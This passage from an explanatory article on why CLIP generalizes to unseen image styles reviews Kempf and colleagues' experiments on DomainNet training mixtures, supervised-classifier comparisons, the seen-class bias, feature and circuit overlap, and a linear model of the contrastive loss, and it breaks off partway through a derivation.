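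The image encoder is a ResNet-50 and the text encoder is a 12-layer transformer, with embeddings of 1,024 numbers. Kempf and colleagues trained each model for 32 epochs in batches of 1,024 pairs, using AdamW with a peak learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 0.2. They trained on each mixture three times with different random seeds. The code is public, and the documentation reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *understanding-clip-ood* specifies the required version of ImageNet-Captions and cleaned copy of DomainNet.

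### Accuracy in each mixture

The table gives CLIP's average accuracy (%) on the 15 test classes over the three runs. The reported spread between runs is at most 2 points and usually about 1.

| Mixture | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| Leave-out-domain | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
| CG low-diversity | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
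| CG high-diversity | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |

A model trained on penguins in four other styles, but on no sketches (Leave-out-domain), classified 30.1% of sketches correctly, compared with 19.5% for a model trained on photographs (Natural-only). Accuracy on clipart rose from 20.3% to 27.4%. The slightly larger training set cannot explain these gains, because CG low-diversity has as many images as Leave-out-domain and did no better than Natural-only.

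Diversity also helped when the training data included part of the test domain. Accuracy rose by 10.5 points on clipart and 8.9 points on sketches from CG low-diversity to CG high-diversity. But training on sketches of the 330 non-test classes did not help with sketches of the test classes, and may have hurt slightly, since Leave-out-domain did a little better than CG high-diversity.

The gains also appear in effective robustness. Kempf and colleagues use accuracy on DomainNet's photographs as the reference and evaluate each model repeatedly during training, which gives a curve for each mixture. On clipart and sketches, the curves for the two diverse mixtures lie clearly above the others. A model trained on more domains therefore classifies more sketches correctly than a Natural-only model with the same accuracy on photographs.

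In the other domains, the benefit was small or absent. Performance on infographics rose by 1.8 points, and performance on paintings did not improve. Kempf and colleagues note that paintings often contain about as much detail as photographs, while sketches and Quickdraw drawings are mostly grey. This may be why training on photographs alone was enough to reach 34.1% on paintings, and why adding clipart and line drawings did not help.

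The domains are not perfectly separated. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that about 11% of the images in DomainNet's Real domain are renditions, so even the Natural-only model probably trained on a few drawings. The small number of test classes is a larger concern. With 15 classes, each contributes up to 6.7 points to balanced accuracy, so large changes in a few classes could produce much of a 10-point gain. The three runs use the same 15 classes, so they do not show how much the results depend on the choice of classes.

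### Which domains help

To find out which domains help with sketches, Kempf and colleagues started from CG low-diversity, which has only photographs and sketches, and added clipart, paintings, infographics and Quickdraw, in that order. At each step they also tried the remaining domains. Some additions raised accuracy on sketches considerably, others did little, and some lowered it slightly. If they kept the most helpful domain at every step, as the design suggests, clipart helped most and Quickdraw least.

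Quickdraw helps little, even though its images are line drawings too. It has more than twice as many images as any other added domain, so in a training set of fixed size it displaces many other useful images. Kempf and colleagues conclude that the benefit depends on both the number of added domains and how they relate to the test domain. They ran this step-by-step experiment only for sketches. For the other test domains, the main table shows only the combined effect of adding all the domains.

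### The gap to models that saw the test classes

The four mixtures leave out the images that would help most, such as sketches of penguins when the test is on sketches. Kempf and colleagues put those images back into the two CG mixtures while keeping the total size the same. Each gap in the table is the resulting gain in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Test domain | Low diversity, test classes included (%) | Gap | High diversity, test classes included (%) | Gap |
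|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | 37.2 | 20.1 | 36.6 | 9.0 |
| Infograph | 21.5 | 10.7 | 18.8 | 6.1 |
| Painting | 45.5 | 14.1 | 41.8 | 7.2 |
| Quickdraw | 56.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 49.8 |
| Sketch | 50.3 | 31.1 | 44.3 | 16.2 |

With high diversity, CLIP reached 28.1% accuracy on sketches without the test classes and 44.3% with them. This 16.2-point gap is 14.9 points smaller than at low diversity, or about half the size. The reduction overstates the benefit of diversity because only 8.9 points came from better accuracy on unseen classes. The other 6.0 came from lower accuracy with the test classes included.

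The maximum was lower with high diversity in all five domains, although the difference on clipart is too small to mean much. This is probably because images in other styles replace images from the test domain. Someone who can collect labelled sketches of every class that matters may therefore do better with photographs and sketches alone. Diversity helps when sketches of some classes are missing. Nguyen and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when mixing web sources diluted the best source for a given test set.

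Kempf and colleagues then put back between 5% and 80% of the missing images. In every domain except Quickdraw, accuracy rose roughly linearly with the number of images restored and reached its maximum only when all of them were back. At that rate, restoring a tenth of the missing sketches would add about 1.6 points at high diversity. A few sketches of penguins were not enough for CLIP to apply everything it had learned from photographs of penguins and sketches of other things. On Quickdraw, accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of images, so the first few drawings helped the most.

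### A compositional reading of the LAION pruning

These experiments suggest a new explanation for an earlier result. Mayilvahanan and colleagues pruned the images most similar to ImageNet-Sketch from LAION, and CLIP still kept most of its accuracy on that test set. Kempf and colleagues liken the unpruned LAION to a mixture that includes the test classes in the test domain. They liken the pruned version to CG high-diversity, because pruning removed the closest matches to the test sketches but left other sketches and many other styles.

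The best match for the pruned CLIP model is a variant of CG high-diversity in which the training sketches show only objects outside the 345 possible answers. This variant reached 36.9% on sketches, 83% of the 44.3% maximum. The pruned CLIP model scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, 89% of the unpruned model's 50.2%. Compositional generalization could therefore explain both results. CLIP might recognise a sketch of a penguin by combining what it learned from other sketches with what it learned from penguins in other styles.

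However, more than 20 million renditions remained in LAION even after the pruning for all six test sets. The pruned model may have done well because it had trained on many other sketches of the same objects, without having to combine objects and a style it had learned separately. Kempf and colleagues call for further analysis to exclude other factors. A direct test would be to remove every sketch of certain classes from LAION and train CLIP again.

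*Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* tests CLIP on images of objects that never appear together in its training data, and finds that frequency in that data accurately predicts performance. Because the combinations never occur there, the prediction must come from how often the individual objects do. This is some evidence that web-trained CLIP models can combine objects they have learned separately. But recognizing two familiar objects in one picture may be easier than recognizing a familiar object in a style in which CLIP has never seen it.

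### Other data, encoders and losses

Kempf and colleagues repeated the experiment with other image encoders, base datasets and training methods. To save computing time, they tested only clipart and sketches, the two domains where diversity had helped most. The new base datasets are CC12M and a smaller web collection, CC3M. ViT-S-32 and Swin-T are transformer-based image encoders. SigLIP is a variant of CLIP's loss that is computed separately for each image-caption pair, and BLIP adds two training tasks, matching images to text and generating text. The models use a ResNet-50, ImageNet-Captions and CLIP's loss except where the table shows a change. All figures are accuracies in per cent.

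| Change | Test domain | Natural-only | Leave-out-domain | CG low-diversity | CG high-diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Clipart | 19.4 | 27.1 | 18.7 | 28.6 |
| | Sketch | 19.6 | 31.8 | 16.4 | 28.6 |
| ViT-S-32 | Clipart | 12.0 | 15.1 | 12.7 | 13.8 |
| | Sketch | 5.9 | 8.2 | 5.8 | 8.3 |
| Swin-T | Clipart | 17.1 | 20.3 | 17.4 | 22.3 |
| | Sketch | 11.3 | 15.2 | 10.4 | 14.0 |
| CC3M | Clipart | 32.2 | 31.6 | 28.4 | 35.5 |
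| | Sketch | 31.5 | 35.1 | 30.5 | 33.6 |
| CC12M | Clipart | 39.6 | 46.1 | 38.5 | 48.7 |
| | Sketch | 48.3 | 51.2 | 41.7 | 51.7 |
| SigLIP | Clipart | 20.4 | 28.1 | 19.2 | 25.7 |
| | Sketch | 19.7 | 26.1 | 16.4 | 27.5 |
| BLIP | Clipart | 37.1 | 61.8 | 35.0 | 55.6 |
| | Sketch | 35.7 | 58.6 | 41.6 | 61.2 |

The results without any change differ slightly from the earlier averages, so they are probably from single runs, and differences of a point or two may be due to chance. The overall pattern still holds, with CG high-diversity beating CG low-diversity in all 14 rows and Leave-out-domain beating Natural-only in 13. The exception is clipart with CC3M, where accuracy fell by 0.6 points.

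The gains were smaller with the transformer encoders, which were also less accurate overall. With ViT-S-32, accuracy on sketches rose by only 2.3 points from a low base of 5.9%. Gains from Natural-only to Leave-out-domain were also smaller with the larger base datasets. On sketches, they were 3.6 points with CC3M and 2.9 with CC12M, compared with 12.2 with ImageNet-Captions. Kempf and colleagues say this is likely because the DomainNet images make up a smaller share of a larger training set and because the web collections already contain some drawings.

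CC12M contains many sketches and clipart images, so a model trained on the Natural-only mixture with CC12M has still been trained on sketches. That model reaches 48.3%, compared with 44.3% for CLIP trained with ImageNet-Captions, high domain diversity and the test classes included. The small gain from adding domains to CC12M suggests that extra domains add little when the web data already cover them. It is weaker evidence about what would happen with millions of photographs and no drawings.

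BLIP gained the most, about 25 points on clipart and 23 on sketches. Its image encoder was pretrained on ImageNet, and its text encoder started from BERT, a pretrained language model. Kempf and colleagues attribute BLIP's high accuracy to this pretraining. Either encoder's pretraining, the larger network or the additional tasks might explain the larger gain, because the experiment did not vary them separately.

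### The failure on Quickdraw

Quickdraw is the only domain where CLIP almost completely failed on the test classes. With high diversity, it correctly classified 50.7% of Quickdraw drawings when it had trained on drawings of the same classes, but only 1.7% when it had not. CLIP can recognise drawings of the test classes, since it reached 51.5% on them after training on Quickdraw drawings of those classes.

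Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions led the model to separate Quickdraw images from photographs of the same objects. Quickdraw images look very different from everything else, so the model might reduce its contrastive loss by grouping them near captions that contain "quickdraw" or "doodle". A new drawing of a penguin would then end up among other Quickdraw drawings, far from the photographs of penguins that could help the model identify it.

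A two-dimensional map of the image embeddings showed Quickdraw apart from the other domains. The suspected cause was captions that named the domain, such as "a doodle of a penguin", so Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP again using only general words, such as "a picture of a penguin".

| Captions for DomainNet images | Quickdraw, seen classes (%) | Quickdraw, unseen classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Half name the style | 50.7 | 1.7 |
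| None name the style | 46.2 | 0.7 |

Without the style words, Quickdraw mixed with the other domains on the map, but accuracy on unseen classes remained close to zero. The captions therefore explain why Quickdraw's embeddings were separate, but not why CLIP failed on unseen classes. A two-dimensional map of 1,024-dimensional embeddings can hide differences, so the domains may match less closely than they appear to.

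### Shared features in the embeddings

Kempf and colleagues next looked for signs that CLIP processes different domains in the same way. They began with the image embeddings and with clipart and sketches, where diversity had helped. A single number in an embedding usually has no clear meaning, so they used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites each embedding as a combination of a few features that are easier to interpret. It turns an embedding $a$ of 1,024 numbers into 4,096 feature activations $h$, and then uses these to reconstruct the embedding as $\hat a$:

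$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_f a), \qquad \hat a = W_g h, \qquad L = \lVert a-\hat a\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert h\rVert_1.$$

The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero. The first term of the loss $L$ rewards an accurate reconstruction, and the second keeps most activations at or near zero.

To measure how much two domains share, Kempf and colleagues took the following steps:

1. For every sketch of a penguin, find the 20 features with the highest activation.
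2. Count how often each feature appears in these lists and keep the $k$ most frequent ones.
3. Do the same for penguins in another domain, such as photographs.
4. Divide the number of features on both lists by $k$.

If $k$ is 5 and the two lists share three features, the overlap is 60%. The final score is the average overlap across the 15 test classes, the other domains and four values of $k$ from 5 to 20.

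This analysis uses the CC12M models because the autoencoder did not find interpretable features in the ImageNet-Captions models. The table compares the change in overlap with the change in accuracy for the same mixtures, both in percentage points relative to Natural-only.

| Test domain | Mixture | Change in feature overlap | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clipart | Leave-out-domain | +7.1 | +6.5 |
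| Clipart | CG high-diversity | +6.9 | +9.1 |
| Sketch | Leave-out-domain | +4.1 | +2.9 |
| Sketch | CG high-diversity | +3.4 | +3.4 |

Kempf and colleagues conclude that CLIP shares more features across domains as its generalization improves. Consistent with this, feature overlap and accuracy both increased more for clipart than for sketches. Within each domain, however, the mixture with the larger increase in overlap had the smaller increase in accuracy. With only four comparisons and a separately trained autoencoder for each model, the evidence for a close relationship between overlap and accuracy is weak.

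### Similar representations and circuits

The Quickdraw embeddings looked well mixed after the change of captions, so Kempf and colleagues examined the layers before them. They suspected that CLIP had learned separate circuits for Quickdraw. A circuit is a set of connected neurons that together perform a computation. A separate circuit could learn to recognise the 330 classes in its training drawings, but it could not use the circuits that recognise penguins in photographs to recognise penguins in drawings.

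They tested this on the model trained without style words. The first test was for representational similarity, which measures whether a layer arranges the classes in the same way in two domains. For each domain, they averaged the layer's output over the images of each class and calculated how similar every pair of classes was. This gives one matrix of similarities per domain, $K$ and $L$. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) compares the two:

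$$\text{CKA}(K,L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K,L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K,K)\,\text{HSIC}(L,L)}}.$$

HSIC, the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, measures how strongly two such matrices are related, much as covariance does for two variables. CKA is a normalized HSIC, just as correlation is a normalized covariance. If penguins are close to lions and far from tractors in both photographs and sketches, and the other classes match too, CKA is close to 1. Quickdraw had the lowest similarity to the other domains, and the difference was larger for the 15 unseen classes.

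To find the circuits they compared, the researchers estimated how much the score for a class would change if a neuron's output were set to zero, and kept the 10% of neurons in each layer with the largest effect. For each of these, they found the three earlier neurons that influenced it most. This produced a graph for every class in every domain, for instance one for penguins in Quickdraw and another for penguins in clipart.

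The simplest comparison divides the number of neurons two circuits share by the number of distinct neurons across both. Two circuits with ten neurons each and six in common have 14 distinct neurons, so their overlap is 6/14, or 0.43. Quickdraw also shared the least with other domains by this measure.

A second comparison, the Weisfeiler-Lehman kernel, also compares the connections between neurons. Each neuron starts with a label that gives its layer and position. In each of three rounds, it gets a new label that combines its current label with those of its neighbours. Two circuits share many labels only if they contain the same neurons with the same connections. On a scale from 0 to 1, Quickdraw's average similarity to the other domains was 0.218, while the other domains averaged 0.268.

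Kempf and colleagues conclude that generalization requires enough sharing of intermediate features and circuits, but their evidence is correlational. They estimated each neuron's causal effect on the class score, but they didn't vary the amount of sharing to see whether generalization changed. Quickdraw is also the only domain where CLIP failed this badly, and its images differ from the rest in many ways, any of which might cause both the failure and the low similarity.

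The circuit similarity scores for individual domains are also inconclusive. Infographics scored 0.246, closer to Quickdraw than to clipart (0.281), yet in the main experiment CLIP came within about 6 points of its maximum on unseen classes in infographics. Within Quickdraw, similarity was 0.218 for seen classes and 0.211 for unseen ones, but accuracy was 46.2% on seen classes and 0.7% on unseen ones. This is compatible with a separate circuit that works only for the classes it was trained on, but it also means that the similarity score alone cannot predict whether CLIP will classify a drawing correctly.

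### When embeddings are sums of their parts

Other research describes more exactly what sharing would have to achieve. Suppose an image's embedding is the sum of a vector for the object and a vector for the style. If a photograph of a cat has the embedding (2, 0), a sketch of a cat (2, 1) and a photograph of a penguin (5, 0), then a sketch of a penguin must have the embedding (5, 1). A classifier that identifies the object from the first number alone will classify the new sketch correctly.

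In *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025) studied how such a structure develops. They trained ResNet-50s on simple images that varied in two properties, such as shape and colour. Each property had $n$ values, and each value appeared in only $k$ combinations during training. With $n = 4$ and $k = 2$, a model trains on 8 of the 16 combinations and has to classify the other 8.

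The models handled new combinations better when they were trained on more values and more combinations, but not when they were trained on more images of the same combinations. They relied on spurious features when diversity was low, and their embeddings became approximate sums only when diversity was high. Uselis and colleagues prove that if embeddings are exact sums, two combinations per value are enough for perfect accuracy on all the others.

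In the CG high-diversity mixture, CLIP sees each test class in five of the six domains and the other 330 classes in all six. If its embeddings were exact sums, this should be enough to recognise the test classes in the sixth domain. The gaps of 16 points on sketches and 50 on Quickdraw suggest that the embeddings are not exact sums, at least at this scale. Uselis and colleagues reached a similar conclusion about OpenAI's CLIP and DINO, which did better than chance on new combinations but were far from perfect. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) also links accuracy on new combinations to this additive structure, in models that include CLIP, SigLIP and DINO.

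These findings don't explain why CLIP would be more robust than a supervised classifier. Kempf and colleagues measured features and circuits only in CLIP, and a classifier trained on the same mixtures might share just as many of them across domains. The ResNet-50s in Uselis and colleagues' study developed their additive structure from labels, without captions.

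## CLIP and supervised classifiers trained on the same domain mixtures

If the variety of its training images fully explains CLIP's advantage, a supervised classifier trained on the same images should do equally well. Fang and colleagues had trained both kinds of model on the same images, but almost all were photographs. Kempf and colleagues could make the comparison with more varied training images because ImageNet-Captions and DomainNet both come with class labels. They trained classifiers on the same four mixtures as CLIP and tested them on the same 15 classes.

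### How the classifiers differ from CLIP in training

ImageNet and DomainNet divide objects into classes differently. ImageNet has more than 100 breeds of dog, while DomainNet has a single class for all dogs. Kempf and colleagues matched the two lists by hand, using the class names, the WordNet hierarchy of word meanings and an image browser. They assigned 450 ImageNet classes to DomainNet classes, often several to one, and relabelled the photographs accordingly. The other 550 ImageNet classes kept their own labels, which makes 895 classes together with DomainNet's 345.

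The classifiers are ResNet-50s, like CLIP's image encoder. The code documentation on Ecosyste.ms calls the classifier's network "rn50-clip", which suggests that it is the modified ResNet-50 used in CLIP. Both models also trained with the same random alterations to the images, such as cropping. The training settings were different:

| Setting | CLIP | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Epochs (passes through the training set) | 32 | 90 |
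| Batch size | 1,024 | 256 |
| Optimizer | AdamW | SGD with Nesterov momentum |
| Highest learning rate | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Learning rate over time | Rises for 500 steps, then falls smoothly | Divided by 10 after epochs 30, 50 and 70 |
| Weight decay | 0.2 | 0.0001 |

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses one learning rate for all of a network's weights, whereas AdamW adjusts the step size for each weight. Both sets of settings largely follow those of Fang and colleagues, although their classifiers started with a learning rate of 0.1.

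### Accuracy on the test classes

The table gives each model's average accuracy (%) on the 15 test classes over three runs. CLIP's figures are the same as in the earlier table.

| Mixture | Model | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only | CLIP | 20.3 | 11.8 | 34.1 | 0.8 | 19.5 |
| | Classifier | 17.6 | 10.9 | 32.6 | 0.7 | 15.0 |
| Leave-out-domain | CLIP | 27.4 | 13.6 | 33.8 | 4.8 | 30.1 |
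| | Classifier | 30.8 | 14.5 | 35.7 | 10.1 | 27.4 |
| CG low-diversity | CLIP | 17.1 | 10.8 | 31.4 | 2.0 | 19.2 |
| | Classifier | 13.2 | 9.7 | 25.1 | 0.0 | 12.0 |
| CG high-diversity | CLIP | 27.6 | 12.7 | 34.6 | 1.7 | 28.1 |
| | Classifier | 25.0 | 12.2 | 28.6 | 0.7 | 22.2 |

CLIP is more accurate than the supervised classifier in 16 of the 20 comparisons. The four exceptions are clipart, infographics, paintings and Quickdraw in the Leave-out-domain mixture, which includes every style except the one being tested. CLIP still leads on sketches in that mixture. In both CG mixtures, which include other classes in the test style, CLIP leads in all five domains.

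Accuracy varied by up to about 2 points between runs, so chance could explain the differences on infographics. The clearest results are the classifier's lead of 5.3 points on Quickdraw in Leave-out-domain and CLIP's leads of 6 to 7 points on paintings and sketches in the CG mixtures. Even these results are based on only 15 classes, so a big difference on one or two classes could account for much of a 6-point lead.

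All the leads are small compared with CLIP's 35-point lead on ImageNet-Sketch in OpenAI's 2021 comparison. The test sets differ, and models this weak have less room for a large gap. Still, the results suggest that most of the original lead came from the training images.

The Natural-only results partly conflict with earlier work. CLIP beat the classifier on sketches by 4.5 points here, although both were trained almost entirely on photographs. In Fang and colleagues' experiment, CLIP did slightly worse on ImageNet-Sketch than a classifier with the same ImageNet accuracy. One reason may be that DomainNet's classes are mostly broad. Feuer and colleagues found that CLIP-style models trained on relatively small datasets had an advantage on broad classes but not on ImageNet's full list. Another may be that about a quarter of the Natural-only photographs come from DomainNet, so their captions always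 name the correct class.

### How much each model gains from diversity

Subtracting the low-diversity results from the high-diversity ones gives the effect of the added domains, in percentage points.

| Mixtures compared | Model | Clipart | Infograph | Painting | Quickdraw | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural-only to Leave-out-domain | CLIP | +7.1 | +1.8 | −0.3 | +4.0 | +10.6 |
| | Classifier | +13.2 | +3.6 | +3.1 | +9.4 | +12.4 |
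| CG low-diversity to CG high-diversity | CLIP | +10.5 | +1.9 | +3.2 | −0.3 | +8.9 |
| | Classifier | +11.8 | +2.5 | +3.5 | +0.7 | +10.2 |

The classifier gained more than CLIP in all ten comparisons, though sometimes by only a fraction of a point. It usually started at a lower accuracy, so it had more room to improve, but its gains were also larger on the logit scale, which partly corrects for this. A model can therefore benefit from domain diversity without captions or a contrastive loss.

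More diverse training data also reduced CLIP's lead in raw accuracy. Averaged over the five domains, CLIP was 1.9 points ahead in Natural-only and 1.8 points behind in Leave-out-domain. Between the two CG mixtures, its lead fell from 4.1 to 3.2 points. If CLIP were simply better at learning from varied images, its lead should have grown with diversity.

### Accuracy on photographs and effective robustness

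Kempf and colleagues nevertheless conclude, based on effective robustness, that CLIP is consistently more robust than the classifiers. As with the four CLIP mixtures, they plot each model's accuracy on the test classes against its accuracy on photographs from DomainNet's Real domain throughout training. A higher curve means higher effective robustness. Both models trained on photographs from the Real domain, which avoids the mismatched reference test set that Shi and colleagues warned about.

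The accuracies in the first results table correspond to the ends of these curves. On clipart in Leave-out-domain, the classifier finishes 3.4 points above CLIP. CLIP can still have the higher curve if the classifier is more accurate on photographs by the end of training. That would not be surprising, since the classifier was also well ahead on photographs when Fang and colleagues trained both models on ImageNet-Captions. An example with invented numbers (%) shows how the two measures can disagree:

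| Model | Photographs | Clipart |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, fully trained | 55 | 27 |
| Classifier, fully trained | 65 | 31 |
| Classifier, partway through training | 55 | 24 |

The fully trained classifier is 4 points more accurate than CLIP on clipart. But when its accuracy on photographs matched CLIP's, it was 3 points less accurate than CLIP on clipart, so CLIP has higher effective robustness.

In the CG mixtures, CLIP scores higher than the classifier on both measures when the classifier is at least as accurate on photographs. In Leave-out-domain, the evidence for CLIP's advantage is weaker. Kempf and colleagues call CLIP's overall advantage slight and acknowledge that classifiers sometimes generalize about as well when the test domain is missing from training. The plot in the main text shows sketches, the only domain where CLIP also has higher raw accuracy in all four mixtures.

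The random-guessing control from earlier is a stricter test. It replaces some of the trained classifier's predictions with random guesses until the classifier is only as accurate on photographs as CLIP, which lowers the classifier's accuracy on clipart by the same proportion. CLIP would remain ahead on clipart only if its accuracy on photographs were less than 89% (27.4/30.8) of the classifier's original accuracy. On Quickdraw, it would have to be less than 48%. CLIP would probably fail this test on Quickdraw, because it reached 65% of the classifier's ImageNet accuracy even in Fang and colleagues' experiment, where it was much less accurate than the classifier.

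Comparing models partway through training also has a drawback. The classifier's learning rate drops sharply at epochs 30, 50 and 70, so a model stopped before the first drop may behave differently from a weaker model that has finished training. Miller and colleagues found that partly trained models usually stay on the same line as fully trained ones, which supports the method, but few of their tests involved a change from photographs to drawings. Training classifiers on random subsets of the images, as Fang and colleagues did, would avoid this problem.

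### The seen-class bias

The classifier reached 10.1% accuracy on Quickdraw without training on any Quickdraw drawings. When its training data included drawings of the 330 other classes, accuracy fell to 0.7% in CG high-diversity and 0.0% in CG low-diversity. The 0.0% score is below the 0.3% expected from random guessing, which suggests that the classifier had learned not to predict the test classes for Quickdraw drawings.

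Kempf and colleagues suspected that both models learn a false rule from the CG mixtures, that every sketch shows one of the classes seen as sketches in training. The rule always holds during training but always fails in the test, where every sketch shows one of the 15 classes missing from the training sketches. They call this the seen-class bias.

The cross-entropy loss shows how a classifier could learn this rule. Take a training image with embedding $z$ and correct class $y$, and let $p_k$ be the probability that the model assigns to class $k$. One step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ updates the weight vector of class $k$ as follows:

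$$w_k \leftarrow w_k + \eta\,\big(\mathbb{1}[k=y]-p_k\big)\,z.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the correct class and 0 for all others, so a sketch of a cat moves the weight vector for "cat" towards the sketch's embedding and every other weight vector away from it. Suppose the embeddings of all sketches share a component. The weight vector for "cat" sometimes moves towards this component, but the one for "penguin" only moves away from it, because no training sketch shows a penguin. The score for "penguin" then falls for all sketches, including sketches of penguins.

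For example, suppose the shape in a test sketch adds 3 to the score for "penguin" and 2 to the score for "cat". If the common part of the embedding subtracts 2 from the "penguin" score and leaves the "cat" score unchanged, the final scores are 1 for "penguin" and 2 for "cat". The classifier therefore predicts "cat", although the shape alone would have given "penguin" the higher score.

CLIP can learn the same bias, because its loss moves each sketch away from the other captions in the batch. If penguins are about as common as the average class, a batch of 1,024 photographs contains one or two penguins. But some captions for photographs contain "photo", so CLIP can also learn that a sketch does not match "photo" without learning that it does not match "penguin". A classifier has no separate output for style, which may make it more prone to the bias.

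The results partly support this. From Leave-out-domain to CG high-diversity, the classifier lost accuracy in every domain, from 2.3 points on infographics to 9.4 on Quickdraw. CLIP gained slightly on clipart and paintings, and its largest loss was 3.1 points, on Quickdraw. However, the training sets have a fixed size, so images from the test domain replaced images in other styles, which alone could have lowered accuracy.

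### Sketches of classes outside the test

To test for the bias directly, Kempf and colleagues replaced the DomainNet sketches in training with sketches from ImageNet-Sketch. They used only ImageNet classes that do not overlap with the 345 DomainNet classes the models choose from in the test. The table compares accuracy (%) on the same test sketches. All three training mixtures also contain photographs and the four other styles.

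| Sketches in training | CLIP | Classifier | CLIP's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Leave-out-domain) | 30.1 | 27.4 | 2.7 |
| 330 of the 345 possible answers (CG high-diversity) | 28.1 | 22.2 | 5.9 |
| Only classes outside the 345 | 36.9 | 30.1 | 6.8 |

The replacement raised CLIP's accuracy by 8.8 points and the classifier's by 7.9. When Kempf and colleagues made the same change to CG low-diversity, which lacks the other styles, CLIP's accuracy rose from 19.2% to 27.1%. Sketches of other objects can therefore help a model recognise new ones, but in the original CG mixtures the seen-class bias cancelled out this benefit.

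CLIP and the classifier gained about the same amount from the replacement, so this experiment does not show that the classifier is much more biased than CLIP. Compared with having no sketches at all, the new sketches raised CLIP's accuracy by 6.8 points but the classifier's by only 2.7. CLIP's larger lead on sketches in the CG mixture therefore seems to come from learning more from sketches of other objects.

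The replacement may also hide the bias instead of removing it. A model could still learn that every sketch shows one of the new classes. But the new classes are not among the 345 possible answers, and none of those 345 appears in the training sketches, so the bias would lower all their scores about equally and leave their ranking unchanged. If a user later added some of the new classes to the possible answers, the errors could return.

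In another experiment, Kempf and colleagues trained CLIP on all the new sketches plus sketches of progressively fewer of the 330 classes. Accuracy generally rose as the number of overlapping classes fell, except at a quarter of the 330 classes and at a single class. The single-class exception may occur because that class becomes the only familiar answer for any sketch. The results suggest that sketches of more varied objects reduce the harm from overlap.

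Kempf and colleagues point out that developers often cannot avoid the overlap entirely, because they usually do not know which classes people will later ask CLIP to choose from. Web-scale data may make the problem less serious. When CLIP was trained on the web collection CC12M, CG high-diversity did slightly better than Leave-out-domain on clipart and sketches. Kempf and colleagues attribute this to the many sketches and clipart images already in CC12M, some of which probably show objects outside DomainNet's classes.

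### Other differences between the models

Both models were trained on the same images, but the comparison does not isolate the effect of captions, partly because the training settings differed. The classifier trained on each image 90 times, compared with 32 for CLIP, and used smaller batches, so it made about 11 times as many weight updates. Identical settings would not necessarily be fairer, since the two losses may work best with different ones. Still, CLIP's leads are small enough that better settings for the classifier might reduce or reverse them.

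CLIP and the classifier may also have chosen among different numbers of classes. CLIP chose among DomainNet's 345, but the classifier has 895 outputs, and Kempf and colleagues do not state whether they ignored the other 550 during testing. They probably did, because they describe the new sketches as showing "non-queried" classes for the classifier too. Also, if the classifier could have answered with those classes, the seen-class bias would have led it to do so, and its accuracy would probably not have risen by 7.9 points. If it did choose among all 895, the comparison understates its accuracy relative to CLIP's, and its lead in Leave-out-domain would be larger if it were limited to the same 345 classes.

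Merging the class lists may also have put the classifier at a disadvantage. ImageNet-Captions has about 460 photographs per ImageNet class on average, so combining more than 100 breeds could give "dog" over 46,000. Each of the 15 test classes corresponds to only one ImageNet class, so a class such as "penguin" has only about 460. Cross-entropy training tends to favour common classes when the image is unclear. CLIP trained on the same photographs, but with captions that do not reduce every breed to a single label.

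CLIP's captions and prompts also contain style words, such as "sketch", that the labels lack. These words could help CLIP separate an object from the style of the picture. Kempf and colleagues removed them from the captions only in the Quickdraw experiment, where CLIP's accuracy on the test classes was so close to zero with or without them that the result doesn't show whether they help. Repeating the test on sketches or paintings, where CLIP clearly outperforms the supervised classifiers, would be more informative.

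The comparison also covers only ResNet-50s and one base dataset. CLIP gained less from diversity when it was trained with transformer encoders and larger web collections, and the classifiers' gains might shrink too. The web collections CC3M and CC12M have captions but no class labels, so repeating the comparison on them would require labelling the images first, perhaps by keyword search as in earlier studies.

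Kempf and colleagues suggest that CLIP's remaining advantage may come from the richness of its captions. However, their two models also differ in the loss and in how they assign classes, so any of these three differences could be responsible.

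## Whether richer captions explain CLIP's advantage

Caption richness is how much a caption says about an image beyond its class. "A brown cow lying under a tree" is richer than "a cow". Kempf and colleagues did not vary caption richness to test whether it explains CLIP's lead. They cite two earlier studies, but Wen and colleagues (2024) measured robustness to class imbalance, not to domain shift, so the case for caption richness depends mainly on the other study. In *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*, Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) argue from a mathematical model and several experiments that diverse images alone do not explain CLIP's robustness, and that the contrastive loss and rich captions are also essential.

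### A linear model of CLIP

Xue and colleagues describe what an image shows by a list of numbers $z$, one for each feature, such as how cow-like the animal looks or how grassy the background is. An image $x$ and its caption $t$ are two encodings of the same list:

$$x = D_I z + \text{noise}, \qquad t = D_T z + \text{noise}.$$

The matrix $D_I$ translates features into pixels, and $D_T$ translates them into words. The image encoder and the text encoder are also matrices, $W_I$ and $W_T$, so the similarity of image $i$ and caption $j$ is $s_{ij} = (W_I x_i)\cdot(W_T t_j)$. A simpler loss, without exponentials, takes the place of CLIP's:

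$$L = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j} s_{ij} \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} s_{ii} \;+\; \frac{\rho}{2}\lVert W_I^\top W_T\rVert_F^2.$$

The first term is the average similarity of mismatched pairs, and the second is the average similarity of matched ones. The third keeps the weights from growing without limit. The best encoders follow in three steps:

1. Write $M = W_I^\top W_T$. Then $s_{ij} = x_i^\top M t_j$, so the loss depends on the two encoders only through $M$.
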